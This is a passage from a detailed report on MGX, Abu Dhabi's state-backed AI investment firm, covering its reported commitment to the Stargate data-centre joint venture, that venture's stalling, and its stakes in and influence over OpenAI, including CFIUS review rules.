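# MGX as an equity partner in OpenAI's Stargate project

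## What is MGX, and what part was it given in Stargate?

On 21 January 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced the Stargate Project, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. It intended to invest $500 billion over four years, and its backers said they would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with OpenAI, named four "initial equity funders": SoftBank, OpenAI, the American software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, a ten-month-old investment firm in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

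President Trump presented the venture at the White House the same day. According to Gerut (2025), in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*, he appeared with Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Son mentioned MGX as an investment partner. Three days later, a Bloomberg report in Mint, *The Abu Dhabi fund helping bankroll Trump's $100 billion AI plan* (2025), described MGX as a firm "that few had heard of".

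SoftBank and OpenAI were the lead partners, SoftBank with "financial responsibility" and OpenAI with "operational responsibility", and Son was to be chairman. Oracle was a funder and also one of the technology partners, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip designers Arm and Nvidia. Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI were to build and operate the computing system together. MGX appears only once in the statement, as a funder, and has no other role.

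The partners also wrote that they were still working to "finalize definitive agreements", so at least some of the binding contracts did not yet exist. They did not publish how much each funder would pay. The press reported a figure of about $7 billion for MGX, which the firm declined to discuss.

An equity investor puts in money for a share of ownership. A lender must be repaid with interest, whether or not the business does well, before the owners receive anything. If a data centre costs $10 billion, for example, the owners might put in $2 billion and borrow the other $8 billion from banks. If the site later sells for $7 billion, the banks take all of it and the owners lose their $2 billion. If it sells for $13 billion, the banks still get only $8 billion (leaving interest aside), and the owners get $5 billion. Equity usually carries votes as well, but the owners' contract determines how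 many and on which decisions. Stargate was to be a joint venture, a company that several firms own together for a particular project.

A fairly small amount of equity can support a great deal of borrowing, so the four equity partners did not necessarily have to contribute the full $500 billion themselves. SoftBank and OpenAI did not state how much of the total they expected to come from equity and how much from borrowing.

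### A firm that a government council created

A state body, the UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, announced MGX in March 2024. The country's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, had established the council that January. The announcement, which G42 published as *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, named G42 and Mubadala as "foundational partners". G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company that runs cloud services and data centres. Mubadala is one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, which invest state money. It had long experience in semiconductors, having been a large investor in the chip designer AMD and created the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries in 2009. G42 and Mubadala had already built a data-centre company, Khazna, together.

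The council gave MGX three fields to invest in: AI infrastructure, semiconductors, and AI technologies, including models, data and robotics. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, called the company a "UAE national champion", a term for a company that a government backs to represent the country in an industry.

The launch statement doesn't break down MGX's shares, and a founding partner is not necessarily an owner. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg, in a report on the launch carried by The Edge Malaysia, that Mubadala and G42 would keep their own portfolios for the time being, while MGX pursued separate deals with new capital from Abu Dhabi's government. They expected MGX's assets under management (the total value of what it invests, for itself and for others) to pass $100 billion within a few years. Tolomia reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI*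 (2026) that MGX would have to invest up to $10 billion a year to reach that total.

The founders also supplied the leadership. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, the chief executive, came from Mubadala, where he ran direct investments. Mubadala's own chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, became vice-chairman of the board. Peng Xiao, who runs G42, took a seat, as did Jassem Al Zaabi, then vice-chairman of the UAE's central bank. Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) reports that the same people were present when the board met in October 2026, with one addition, Martin Edelman.

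### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices

MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the brother of the UAE's president. He is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. He still held both posts in October 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026). He chairs G42 and chaired the council that created MGX.

Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the country's largest sovereign wealth fund at about $1 trillion, and International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). He led an ADIA board meeting as recently as 26 November 2026, according to Aletihad's *بحضور منصور بن زايد وخالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد* (2026). In June 2026, he led a session of the emirate's Investment Affairs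 Council on the results of its biggest sovereign funds, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026).

Sheikh Tahnoon lost one post in January 2026, when Abu Dhabi folded ADQ, a $263 billion state fund he chaired, into L'imad, a new investment vehicle under the crown prince. Semafor noted that the announcement did not mention Sheikh Tahnoon. In early 2025, while he was still chairman, ADQ had set up a $25 billion partnership in the United States to generate power for data centres.

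Bloomberg put the whole "empire" at $1.5 trillion at the time of the Stargate announcement, before the loss of ADQ. ADIA alone accounts for about two-thirds of that figure, so most of it is state wealth that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees rather than a fortune he owns. A company that takes money from MGX has an investor whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser.

### The $49 billion fund, and whether MGX is still a state fund

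In July 2026 MGX closed its first fund, MGX Fund I, which had $49 billion in commitments against a target of $45 billion and had already invested in 14 companies. Commitments are money that investors promise to pay when the fund's manager asks for it. According to A. Sreenivasa Reddy in the newspaper Aletihad, MGX described the investors as institutional and private ones from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. MGX did not name them.

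Observers disagree about what to call MGX. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* describes it as "state-owned". Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, thought it now looked less like a traditional Gulf sovereign fund and more like a global asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money. This comparison has some merit, because outside investors want their money back at some point, whereas a state fund can wait decades for its returns. In October 2026, MGX's board discussed how to use some of its holdings to give investors cash early.

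But the change is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Dina, drawing on Bloomberg, listed the sources of the money as regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutions. Sovereign wealth funds are government money too, and without names or amounts, outsiders can't work out how much of the $49 billion is private. MGX now puts outside investors' capital at risk, but there is little sign that this has changed who makes the decisions. Investors in a fund of this kind usually leave the choice of deals to the manager, and the manager's board is still the one from 2024, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon.

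When SoftBank and OpenAI named MGX as a funder of Stargate, the government of Abu Dhabi was the only publicly known source of its money, so "state fund" is a fair description of MGX at that time. In August 2025, more than six months after the White House event, MGX was only considering whether to raise money from third parties. People familiar with its plans spoke of up to $25 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Weighs Raising Billions for AI Investment Fund* (2025). By late 2026, "state-controlled asset manager" is probably a closer description.

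### Why OpenAI wanted the money, and why Abu Dhabi offered it

OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that develop the most capable AI models. Its main expense is compute, the chips and data centres it needs to train those models and run them for customers. In the joint statement, the partners referred to "additional compute to train leading models", beyond what OpenAI was already renting from Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

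No company of OpenAI's size could pay for Stargate out of its own sales. Spread over four years, $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year. Even in September 2026, after very fast growth, OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year, according to Gulf News, and the company was still losing money. The rest had to come from lenders and investors, and lenders want owners to put money in first because that money takes the first losses. Gulf states with oil revenue are among the few investors that can put billions of dollars into buildings and chips that may take years to pay off.

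Bloomberg reported in 2023 that OpenAI had discussed funding for a new chip venture with G42, which was already its partner for expansion in the UAE and the surrounding region. MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm, had invested in OpenAI before the Stargate announcement, so it joined the project as an existing shareholder in the company that would use the data centres.

Abu Dhabi has also stated its motives, mostly in promotional terms. The UAE Embassy (2024) in Washington described a national shift "from oil and gas to data and 'compute'". At the first meeting of MGX's board that year, according to a state news agency report printed by Aletihad, Al Idrissi spoke of creating an "AI-focused investment powerhouse for Abu Dhabi". Xiao had the larger ambition of "shaping the AI roadmap of the world". He had also given a more specific reason for investing in America. G42 was cutting back in China and had pledged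 to invest in Western markets, where its main AI partners operate, to calm American worries about its ties to Beijing.

MGX also had a profit motive. When it bought more OpenAI shares in 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, Abu Dhabi's media office attributed the purchase to the firm's confidence in OpenAI's "accelerating product momentum and revenue growth" (The National, 2025).

Statements like these come from people with something to promote, but MGX's deals support them. By the time of the Stargate announcement, MGX had joined the American asset manager BlackRock and Microsoft in a $30 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Later in 2025 it joined a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, and in its review of that year the board discussed further "gigawatt-scale" building in the United States, according to Aletihad. (The industry measures its biggest sites by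 the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Abu Dhabi clearly wanted a place in American AI infrastructure, and besides Stargate, MGX had ways in that did not depend on OpenAI.

### Three things that share the story

News reports often confuse three separate matters, and the confusion has grown since OpenAI began using the name Stargate for all its data-centre deals, whoever owns the sites.

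The Stargate joint venture was announced in January 2025, with SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as its intended owners. A shareholder would have a claim on data centres in the United States and on whatever OpenAI pays to use them.

MGX's shares in OpenAI are a claim on the AI developer itself, including its models, products and future profits. MGX bought them over several funding rounds. Most recently, it co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). The shares are separate from Stargate, and money MGX spends on them does not count towards any commitment to the joint venture.

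Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI, G42 and others announced in May 2025. G42 is the Emirati partner in this project, and MGX's role as a funder of the American venture gives it no stake in Stargate UAE. The two firms are still closely linked. G42 helped to found MGX, G42's chief executive sits on MGX's board, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both.

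## How much did MGX commit, and was the joint venture ever built?

The partners never built the joint venture in the form they announced. OpenAI got its data centres through separate contracts with Oracle, SoftBank and others, and press accounts of those contracts do not mention a role for MGX. It is also unclear how much MGX planned to invest. The usual figure, $7 billion, comes from a single press report, and the outlets that repeated it disagree about whether the money was to come from MGX alone.

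### The $7 billion figure

On 22 January 2025, the day after the launch, Altman told some colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* (2025). OpenAI would effectively hold 40% of the venture, which Altman described as a kind of extension of OpenAI. His remarks implied that SoftBank would also hold 40%, leaving 20% for everyone else.

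The trade publication Data Center Dynamics took the report to mean that Oracle and MGX would invest "a combined $7bn". Bloomberg, in a story published in Mint, reported that MGX alone planned to contribute about $7 billion. In a third version, Oracle and MGX would each pay $7 billion.

Arithmetic narrows this down, though only by inference. If $19 billion buys 40% and every partner pays the same price for its shares, the venture's total equity is $47.5 billion. OpenAI and SoftBank supply $38 billion of that, leaving $9.5 billion for everyone else. That is too little for MGX and Oracle to contribute $7 billion each. They could contribute $7 billion combined, leaving $2.5 billion for other investors, or MGX could contribute $7 billion alone if Oracle paid no more than about $2.5 billion.

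| Who was to pay the $7 billion | Equity from all four partners | Share that $19 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and MGX together | $45 billion | 42% |
| MGX alone, with Oracle adding $2.5 billion | $47.5 billion | 40% |
| Oracle and MGX, $7 billion each | $52 billion | 37% |

Altman may well have been using round numbers, in which case even 37% is not far off. The partners might also have paid different prices for their shares. OpenAI, for example, could have received some of its shares for being the venture's operator and customer. The safest description of MGX's reported commitment is "up to $7 billion", which would have bought it roughly 15% of the venture at most.

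MGX's commitment was smaller than some observers expected. When the partners announced Stargate, the technology writer Siegler guessed that SoftBank and MGX would make the two largest contributions. By Altman's account, OpenAI was to contribute more than two and a half times as much as MGX, even though OpenAI was losing money and MGX had Abu Dhabi's wealth behind it.

### Where the rest was to come from

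Using the combined figure, the four partners' equity came to $45 billion. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that this left $55 billion of the first $100 billion to raise. Another $400 billion would be needed after that. Much of the remaining money was to be debt. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), SoftBank would be responsible for the borrowing, and the later $400 billion would come from current investors, new investors and lenders.

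By February SoftBank was studying project financing, which is sometimes used for pipelines and oil fields. Lenders advance money against the cash that the finished project should earn, so the owners need less of their own at the start. People familiar with the talks told The Japan Times (2025) that, in one scenario, the four partners would put in about 10% of the overall cost as equity and borrow much of the remainder. For a $500 billion programme, that would be about $50 billion, close to the $47.5 billion that Altman's figures imply. The January commitments may therefore have been most of the equity the partners planned to supply for the whole programme, not just its first stage.

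A plan like this works only if lenders believe the customer will keep paying for many years. The customer was OpenAI, whose own $19 billion contribution was already in doubt. The company had raised only about $20 billion in its history, some of it as cloud computing credits, so it would probably have to sell shares or borrow to pay its part.

Within days of the launch, Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company and was then a White House official, claimed that the venture did not have the money. Altman denied it. Musk had a point about cash in hand, because the reported commitments covered less than half of the $100 billion that the partners had said they would begin deploying immediately. But large construction projects often raise most of their money as they go, and in January 2025 it was still possible that Stargate would do the same.

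### How the venture stalled

In March 2025 Oracle reported $130 billion in future contracts, none of them from Stargate, according to *Larry Ellison's Oracle just reported $130 billion in future contracts* (Gerut, 2025). In June Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that Stargate had not yet been formed. A Delaware company called Stargate LLC does exist, but the partners still had to agree on who would pay, who would own the sites and who would control them.

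*The Wall Street Journal* reported in July that OpenAI and SoftBank had not secured a single data centre through the venture, and had reduced their near-term goal to a small one in Ohio by the end of the year. According to The Decoder, an AI news site that summarised the report, the two companies were arguing over where to build, including over the use of land controlled by SB Energy, an energy developer affiliated with SoftBank.

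According to the same report, which has the most direct evidence on MGX, neither MGX nor Oracle had a binding agreement on its role six months after the White House event. The Decoder added that neither had made a concrete promise to invest. So whatever Altman told his colleagues in January, MGX seems to have intended to invest $7 billion without being obligated to.

In July, OpenAI agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, without waiting for its partners to settle their differences. It would pay Oracle more than $30 billion a year for the capacity, starting in three years. Altman told employees that OpenAI now expected to exceed the $500 billion commitment, according to a memo quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025).

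He could say so because OpenAI was by then using the name Stargate in its wider sense, for what OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* called its "AI infrastructure platform". For example, OpenAI counted the programme's first site, in Abilene, Texas, as Stargate although SoftBank had no part in it. Blue Owl Capital, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure were developing the site together and leasing it to Oracle.

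When OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites in September 2025, they described the January launch as their own, leaving out MGX. This may have been shorthand, but it is consistent with MGX having had little to do in the programme.

### From one venture to separate leases

In February 2026 The Information reported that the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centres, citing three people involved in what it called a "shelved idea". The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* reports that OpenAI tried to build its own data centres after three-way talks with Oracle and SoftBank broke down over responsibilities and structure. Lenders refused to finance them because OpenAI had heavy losses and an unproven business model. The original plan had the same weakness, since any loan to the joint venture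 would also have depended on OpenAI's payments.

OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank separately. It agreed with Oracle to share any savings as well as the cost of delays and overruns. It reached a compromise with SoftBank over a one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, where SB Energy would develop and own the site while OpenAI signed a long lease and controlled the design.

In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favour of large two-party deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI had also put a British project on hold and given up a lease in Norway, which Microsoft took over. In August OpenAI agreed to lease a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That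 campus alone is meant to be as large as the whole programme announced at the White House.

OpenAI's reply is that Stargate is an "umbrella for our compute strategy", and that it had contracted for 10 gigawatts years ahead of schedule. As an answer about compute this is reasonable. The January statement promised infrastructure for OpenAI, and OpenAI is getting it, though not quite as planned: The Information reported that it missed a goal of securing 10 gigawatts from SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025, and had turned to Amazon, Google and the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras. (Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's total includes other suppliers or later contracts.)

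Who owns the sites matters a great deal to an equity partner, though. When OpenAI leases a campus from SB Energy, the rent goes to SB Energy and its backers, not to the joint venture's shareholders. MGX gets nothing from such a lease unless it has separately invested in the landlord.

### Did MGX pay anything?

Several reports could be read as evidence that MGX put money into Stargate. Axios wrote two days after the launch that Oracle and MGX had "also" contributed to the first $100 billion. In mid-2025, AI Magazine's *OpenAI & Oracle* cited the *Financial Times* as reporting that Stargate had raised about $50 billion from its founding partners, including MGX. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) still called MGX one of the programme's main financiers.

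None of these reports gives a sum that MGX paid, a payment date or a site that received the money. The Axios report came out when the partners had not yet signed their final contracts. "Raised" probably meant "promised", because the $50 billion is so close to the total of the original commitments. Bloomberg also reported in August 2025 that the project had not yet raised any of its $500 billion.

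MGX most likely paid little or nothing into the joint venture, although only the partners' accounts could settle this. It reportedly had no contract in July 2025, and investors rarely hand over billions of dollars without one. The venture made no progress after that. Reports on the Abilene and Milam County sites do not list MGX among the owners. Another of MGX's US investments could still give it an indirect interest in a data centre that OpenAI uses, but that would not be the stake announced in January 2025.

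### The second promise, in exchange for chips

In May 2025 the UAE made another promise to pay for American data centres, but this time it needed export licences in return. It wanted a large number of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, which companies cannot ship to the UAE without a licence from the US Commerce Department.

During President Trump's visit that month, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the UAE would reciprocate by investing in, building or financing data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. A week later OpenAI, G42, Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, which would take up one gigawatt of the campus. They planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, and linked the project to further Emirati investment in Stargate sites in America.

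Approval for the chips came later, in stages. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia sales to the UAE, after the Emiratis had made concrete plans to invest the same amount in the United States. Those first licences did not cover G42, the Emirati partner in Stargate UAE, but in November the department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Under the reported sequence, the department could enforce the bargain by withholding the next licence if the Emirati money did not arrive, leverage that the joint venture's partners never had over MGX.

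In March 2025, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, across many industries. UAE Preferred's *MGX Joins US Partners in $500 Billion US AI Infrastructure Partnership ‘Stargate’* (2025), a promotional page, counts MGX's part in Stargate towards that total. MGX had joined Stargate two months before the pledge, so the $1.4 trillion appears to include at least some money that had already been promised.

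The May agreement set a ratio rather than an amount, so the UAE's obligation can only be estimated roughly. OpenAI and its partners priced 10 gigawatts in the United States at $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. If building in Abu Dhabi costs about the same, the UAE would owe about $50 billion of investment in the United States for all of Stargate UAE, including about $10 billion for the first 200 megawatts. Even that $10 billion is more than MGX's reported commitment to the joint venture.

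The promise was the UAE's, however, and the governments did not name MGX as the payer. MGX is an obvious channel, since Abu Dhabi created it to invest in AI infrastructure, and its purchases of American data-centre companies could count towards it under the words "invest in". Other Emirati funds could pay instead. The White House's terms also cover American data centres in general, so the UAE could keep its promise without investing in Stargate.

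## What does MGX own in OpenAI, and what say does that give it?

MGX owns a stake in OpenAI, probably a few per cent at most, though neither company appears to have disclosed its size. A stake that small does not let MGX choose OpenAI's directors. Any influence MGX has comes mainly from OpenAI's need for money, which OpenAI found harder to raise in autumn 2026.

### The purchases

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, in a $6.6 billion round led by the New York venture firm Thrive Capital. It invested again in 2025 at a $300 billion valuation. In October 2025, it was also among the buyers when current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of their own shares, a sale that raised no money for OpenAI.

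| Date | Size of the sale | Valuation of OpenAI | What $1 billion bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 0.64% |
| 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 0.33% |
| October 2025 (employee shares) | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | 0.20% |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 0.12% |
| November 2026 (first part) | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.08% |

The table above is probably incomplete. It lists four purchases, but MGX and Varghese both count five follow-on investments by March 2026, which implies six purchases in all. MGX may be counting instalments of one round separately.

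OpenAI listed MGX as a co-lead of the $122 billion round, but most of the money came from three other companies. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI (2026) raised another $3 billion or more from individuals through banks. That left less than $9 billion for Microsoft, MGX, four other financial co-leads and 19 further institutions. A week earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) had described this remaining portion as a separate financing with five co-leads, including MGX. Even if MGX supplied $3 billion, a third of the remainder, it got only about 0.35% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation.

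MGX played a larger part in the next round, relative to other investors. In September 2026 OpenAI sought to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early October MGX was discussing a syndicate of UAE funds that might invest as much as $10 billion, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other investors held back, and OpenAI lowered its target to $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion.

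The UAE group was then expected to be the round's largest investor, with billions of dollars promised, while SoftBank and the American fund Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*. OpenAI closed the first $11 billion on 6 November. Investors confirmed that MGX and SoftBank had taken part but did not say how much either had invested, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

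The rest of the round had still not closed at the start of December. The *Financial Times* reported on 1 December that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). CNBC had reported $15 billion in mid-November. That total may have included money that investors had promised but not yet paid, though this is a guess.

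At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1% of OpenAI costs $12.5 billion, about a quarter of MGX's first fund. The $10 billion that the UAE syndicate discussed would buy 0.8%, shared among several funds. MGX's earlier purchases bought more of OpenAI per dollar because the company was much cheaper then. If MGX had invested $1 billion in each of the five sales in the table, it would now own about 1.1%, worth roughly $14 billion. This estimate accounts for dilution, which happens because each new share OpenAI issues makes existing shares a smaller part of the whole.

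MGX would have needed to invest about $4.5 billion each time to reach 5% on the same pattern. That would have been more than two-thirds of a 2024 round that another firm led, so a 5% stake is unlikely, although unidentified purchases could raise the total. Outsiders may learn more when OpenAI lists its shares. An American prospectus has to name anyone who owns more than 5%, but MGX may not appear if it owns less.

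### Stakes in rivals and in data centres

MGX has also invested in OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It co-led a $30 billion round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, joined another that valued it at $965 billion, and bought more shares when the company went public in November 2026. An MGX spokesperson on 19 November put the unrealised profit on its Anthropic shares at about $20 billion, Varghese reported.

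That figure gives a rough minimum for MGX's stake in Anthropic, but there is no comparable figure for OpenAI. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), and the $20 billion gain is 1.3% of that. If the shares were still trading near the listing price, MGX owned more than 1.3%, because its holding is worth the gain plus whatever it paid. MGX's stake in Anthropic could easily be as large as its stake in OpenAI.

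MGX also invested in a third frontier lab, Elon Musk's xAI, by joining a $20 billion round. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so MGX presumably now holds SpaceX shares. SpaceX also leases computing capacity to others, and MGX's directors noted the growth of that business in October. In France, MGX is planning up to 3 gigawatts of data centres with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which will have priority access to them.

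MGX's main American data-centre holding is Aligned Data Centers, which it and its partners have finished buying and have committed a further $5 billion to expand. One of those partners is the AI Infrastructure Partnership, MGX's investment vehicle with BlackRock and Microsoft, which Nvidia later joined. According to *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026), the partnership was in exclusive talks in September 2026 to buy data centres worth up to $25 billion in Australia, Japan and Malaysia from Stack Infrastructure.

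It is unclear whether any of these sites serve OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI named Oracle, SoftBank and SB Energy as its data-centre partners, and Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave as its cloud providers. It did not name Aligned or the AI Infrastructure Partnership. But cloud companies often rent buildings from firms like Aligned, so OpenAI's models could run in one of those buildings even if OpenAI had no contract with the owner. The owner would collect rent and control the building and its power supply, but would not normally have access to the data on its tenants' machines.

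### Who chooses OpenAI's directors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation has controlled the business, OpenAI Group. It appoints all the Group's directors and can remove them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights rather than from how many ordinary shares the Foundation owns, so selling more shares to investors does not weaken it.

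At the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors, including MGX, the remaining 47%. Later rounds have reduced those percentages. The March 2026 round alone would reduce the Foundation's stake to about 22% once all the money arrives. SoftBank put its stake at about 13% after that round, several times what MGX is likely to own. Even SoftBank cannot appoint a director by voting its shares.

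OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that, on questions of safety and security, directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. So if an investor wanted a model released sooner to raise revenue and the dispute was about safety, the board would not be supposed to take that financial interest into account. People outside the boardroom can't easily check how strictly the directors follow this rule.

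Ordinary investors mostly get a claim on OpenAI's value and profits, but Delaware law gives them a few other tools. For example, shareholders who together own at least 2% of an unlisted public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance those interests properly. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, 2% is $25 billion of shares, so MGX would probably need other shareholders to join it. After a listing, the threshold falls to $2 million of shares, which MGX and thousands of other investors could meet.

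### A seat at TikTok, and none known at OpenAI

No MGX executive was on OpenAI's board when the company restructured. An observer seat, which lets an investor attend board meetings without voting, would be unusual. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, and OpenAI said it would instead brief major partners and investors at regular meetings.

One OpenAI director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, has a business link to MGX. He joined the board in January 2025 and runs Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), the BlackRock company that invests with MGX in the AI Infrastructure Partnership and in Aligned. He does not represent MGX, and his duties as a director are to OpenAI, but he would have a conflict of interest if OpenAI were deciding whether to rent from a company that GIP and MGX own.

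MGX's information rights are harder to establish, because they would be in a private contract. Large investors commonly receive regular financial statements, but Landymore, drawing on the *Financial Times*, described OpenAI's investors as frustrated with how little they could see of the company's finances. In September 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. There is no public sign that MGX had better figures than the other investors.

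MGX also took 15% of the joint venture that in January 2026 took over data protection, content moderation and the recommendation algorithm for TikTok in the United States. Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake each took the same share, and an MGX executive, David Scott, became one of seven directors. At the valuation of about $14 billion given by US officials, 15% would cost $2.1 billion. At OpenAI's latest price, the same sum would buy about 0.17% of the company and, under OpenAI's rules, no right to a director. MGX can evidently get a formal say when it buys a large part of a smaller company, but nothing known about its OpenAI purchases suggests that it got one there.

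### When CFIUS can step in

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, can examine any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. The regulations define control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. An investor with 10% or less of the votes does not count as having control if its purpose is purely passive.

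CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technologies, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data. OpenAI probably qualifies, if only because people give ChatGPT a great deal of information about their health. But even then, the investment must give the foreign investor at least one of these rights:

- a seat on the board, an observer seat or the right to nominate someone to either
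- access to important technical information that is not public
- a part in the company's decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

Ordinary financial reports do not count as technical information. MGX could therefore receive OpenAI's quarterly accounts without meeting any of the tests, but a briefing on how OpenAI trains an unreleased model might meet the second test. The tests depend much more on an investor's rights and access than on the size of its stake. If MGX later gained an observer seat, that could be open to review even if it bought no more shares.

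State-backed buyers face a stricter filing rule. They must notify CFIUS before acquiring 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive business if a single foreign government holds 49% or more of the buyer. For an investment fund, the 49% test looks at who owns the firm managing it, so the outside money in MGX's first fund would not take MGX outside the rule. The 25% threshold is far above anything MGX is likely to own in OpenAI, though, and above its 15% of the TikTok venture. (A separate filing rule covers some businesses with export-controlled technology, whatever the investor's size.)

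CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it could have reviewed MGX's AI investments without the public knowing. OpenAI did not mention a review when it announced the March 2026 round. The Aligned purchase would be a more natural deal for CFIUS to review, since MGX and its partners bought the whole company, and the contract between them may give MGX a say in running it.

If MGX's OpenAI shares carry only the usual rights of a small investor, CFIUS may have no authority to review the investment. Its rules are meant to separate investors who can direct a company or see its technology from those who only supply money. The rules do not cover the influence an investor may gain because a company expects to need its money again.

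### Influence that needs no votes

OpenAI expects to need more money. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres by July 2026. Its operating loss in the most recent quarter was $13.5 billion, more than the $11 billion it raised in November, though the comparison is rough because an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. OpenAI also can't yet draw on $35 billion of Amazon's money, which depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. It plans to list in 2027.

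In March the UAE's money was a small part of a very large round. By November OpenAI was raising a smaller round from more hesitant investors, and the UAE group was expected to be the biggest backer. An investor in that position can make informal requests, and the company has a reason to listen even without a threat. OpenAI had also tried to sell these shares at a price it set itself, without the lead investor who would normally negotiate one, and then had to accept a lower valuation. This shows that investors as a group had bargaining power over the price, but it isn't evidence that MGX asked for anything else.

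On 2 November 2026, four days before OpenAI closed the first part of the round, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed agreements with several of the emirate's institutions. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, gives the details of three:

- Abu Dhabi's government will use OpenAI's models to help officials check applications for permits and certificates against its rules. A pilot already covers food imports, and officials make the final decisions.
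- Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks, in a deal with OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42.
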